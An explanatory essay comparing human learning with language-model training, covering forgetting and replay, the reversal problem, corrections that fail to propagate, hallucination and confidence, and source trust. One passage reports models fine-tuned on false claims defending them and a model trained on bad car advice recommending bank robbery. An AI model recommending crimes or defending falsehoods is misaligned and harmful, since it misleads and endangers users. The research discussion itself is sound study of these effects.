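McClelland revised the theory in 2013 after animal experiments suggested that the neocortex can learn new information quickly when it fits what is already stored there. In his simulations, a network of the same type also learned such information quickly, with little interference. Results from language models are consistent with this, since fine-tuning on facts a model has partly learned does much less harm than fine-tuning on entirely new facts.

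Teachers return to old material at intervals because spaced review makes memories last longer than the same amount of study in one block. Replay, which mixes old facts or general text into later training, similarly helps models retain what they learned. But people also forget when they aren't studying anything new, while a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it, so replay is needed only during new training. The replayed examples also don't have to include the facts at risk. Chen and colleagues protected most of a set of facts by replaying a tenth of it, whereas students wouldn't normally revise for an exam by reviewing only a tenth of the material.

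### Putting a new fact to use

Someone who learns that a particular woman directed a film can usually name her when asked who directed it. The psychologist Michael Kahana reported in a 2002 review of word-pair experiments that people recall the pairs about equally well in both directions. Berglund and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, a language model can be near-perfect in the trained direction but no better than chance in the other.

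However, people often fail to use what they know. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once, then had to work out how doctors could destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The same approach works, with weak rays aimed from several directions, but only a minority thought of it before the experimenters told them the story might help. Similarly, a model that has only been trained on a fact often misses a conclusion it would draw if the fact were in its prompt.

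Language models and human learners are most alike when an old belief survives a correction. In 1994, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed a closet full of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

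Corrected models behave similarly, though probably for different reasons. In HalluEditBench, several methods corrected an answer but did little or nothing to improve answers to follow-up questions that depended on it. A reader has built an account of the fire and is reluctant to leave a gap in it, while a model's training may not have changed the weights that produce the other answers.

Still, for both people and models, it helps to supply what follows from a correction as well as the correction itself. Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better for people when it came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. Lampinen and colleagues got better results with models when they added the consequences of a fact to the training text.

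### Knowing what one doesn't know

Karpathy's lecture gives an example of how training can teach a model to sound sure. A person who writes the target answer to "Who is Genghis Khan?" either knows the answer or looks it up, then writes it in a confident tone. The model learns the tone along with the answer. Karpathy then asked Falcon 7B, an older model, about Orson Kovacs, a name he made up. In three attempts, it described him as a science fiction writer, a character from a 1950s television show, and a former minor league baseball player.

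A student who copies an answer from the board usually remembers needing to copy it. An SFT example doesn't record whether the model already knew the answer, so the developer has to test the model first to decide when the target should be "I don't know". Karpathy describes how Meta did this for Llama 3, by writing questions about passages from the training data and checking which questions the model answered correctly.

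Kalai and colleagues compare hallucinating models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing. The difference, they argue, is that people also learn outside school, where a confident wrong answer can have bad consequences, while developers judge models mostly by exam-like tests.

Nor are people free of false confidence, since hypercorrection could not exist without confident errors. But there is some evidence that they can tell more about their answers than their confidence ratings show. Metcalfe and Eich gave students the right answer whenever they made a mistake, and a false but plausible answer whenever they were right. They measured whether confidence went along with later recall of that answer by comparing pairs of questions from the same student:

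γ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (pairs that agree + pairs that disagree)

A pair of questions agrees if the student recalled the new answer only for the one they had been more confident about. For errors, γ averaged 0.29, which means about 65% of the pairs agreed. For right answers followed by false ones, it was 0.11, which is not reliably different from zero. The difference between the two values wasn't statistically significant in this experiment. The researchers base their conclusion on five experiments, in which people hypercorrected their mistakes but not their right answers.

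Models sometimes hold similar information, since Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that picked out right answers the model never gave. But models don't seem to use it well when they receive feedback. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had read earlier in a conversation from pairs they had imagined. Corrective feedback lowered the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 14%, and the ratings did not reliably depend on whether each answer was right.

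Models are also poor at finding their mistakes without help. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Li's explanation is that the stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. People also need help. According to a 2023 review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, hearing only that an answer is wrong helps little, and feedback has to include the right answer. Reinforcement learning also fails to provide the right answer when every answer in a group is wrong.

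### Deciding whom to believe

A student can remember what a teacher said without believing it. Metcalfe and Eich's experiments show this because they tested memory and belief separately. For each question, the students first had to type the new answer, which had appeared in red, whether or not they thought it was true. Later they had to give the true answer. Nobody told them which red answers were true in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 they found out as soon as each one appeared.

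| First answer and red word | Recalled the red word, not told / told (%) | Gave the true answer later, not told / told (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, then a true word | 58 / 67 | 48 / 66 |
| Right answer, then a false word | 68 / 58 | 60 / 85 |

In Experiment 1, students recalled 68% of the false words and also gave the true answer to 60% of the same questions. Those figures add up to 128%, so in at least 28% of cases they must have remembered the false word and rejected it. Knowing which words were false raised the share of true answers to 85%.

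Students can learn a statement without accepting it, but ordinary SFT doesn't separate the two. Training raises the probability of the target text, whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a careless annotator. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims often defended them later. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained on bad advice about cars went on to recommend bank robbery. Students given the same advice might lose faith in their teacher, but they wouldn't start recommending crimes.

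People aren't reliable judges of sources either. When students had made a confident mistake, they took in a false correction as readily as a true one. Metcalfe and Eich think that in these cases people lack the knowledge to check the feedback. A model probably lacks it too when it receives a false correction about a village it has never learned about.

Models can learn to treat sources differently if the training text labels them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on definitions marked with one of two random tags. One tag marked definitions that were consistent with the question-and-answer pairs in the data, and the other marked definitions that weren't. In later training, the model made more use of new definitions that had the first tag. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a website's name in front of useful text helped a model store more of it when most of the data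 was junk. A developer could also label corrections by source, but the labels would have to distinguish more reliable records from less reliable ones, which they can't do if every record in the file is a trusted correction.

### Do human study habits help models?

Karpathy told Patel that people use a book less as something to absorb than as a set of prompts to think, argue and connect ideas, and that models have no such stage when they train on one. Methods such as Active Reading, which uses quizzes and timelines, can still look like evidence that models learn as people do.

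If these habits help because models learn like people, other good study habits should help too, even when they add no new text. Self-testing is one of the best-supported. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students who studied a passage once and then tried three times to write it down from memory recalled 61% of it a week later. Students who studied it four times recalled 40%. The first group got no feedback, so trying to remember must itself have strengthened the memory. But answering a question doesn't change a model's weights. If a developer then trains the model on its answer without checking it, the training may reinforce any error it contains.

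Ordering lessons from easy to hard doesn't carry over well to language models either. Many teams in the first BabyLM competition tried it, and the organisers reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful.

Some methods that would make no sense for a student work well for models. Golovneva and colleagues reduced the reversal problem by training on text with its words in reverse order, and Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting by mixing in random strings of words. So resembling good study can't be the general reason why a training method works.

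Most of the benefit of Active Reading probably comes from the text it produces. The amount of text can't be the reason, because the same amount of plain paraphrase did far worse. The study strategies lead the model to write the same facts in different contexts and directions, and to state conclusions that a reader would otherwise have to draw. A person can do much of this in their head, but for a model it seems to work best when the restated facts and conclusions are in the training data.

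Karpathy's main worry about such text is that it lacks variety. He told Patel that if you ask a model to think about the same chapter ten times, you get ten very similar results, and a model that keeps training on them gets worse. This may be why plain paraphrases stopped helping early in the Active Reading experiments. Active Reading kept improving results, perhaps because the model generates different strategies before it writes the text. The experiments did not test whether this would continue through many rounds of a model training on its own writing.

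The analogy works better for practice with an answer key, since reinforcement learning also improves a model through its own attempts. But Karpathy says people don't learn this way. A student who finally solves a problem thinks back over which steps were useful. The usual form of reinforcement learning checks only the final answer and, if it is right, makes every step that led to it more probable, including the mistaken ones.
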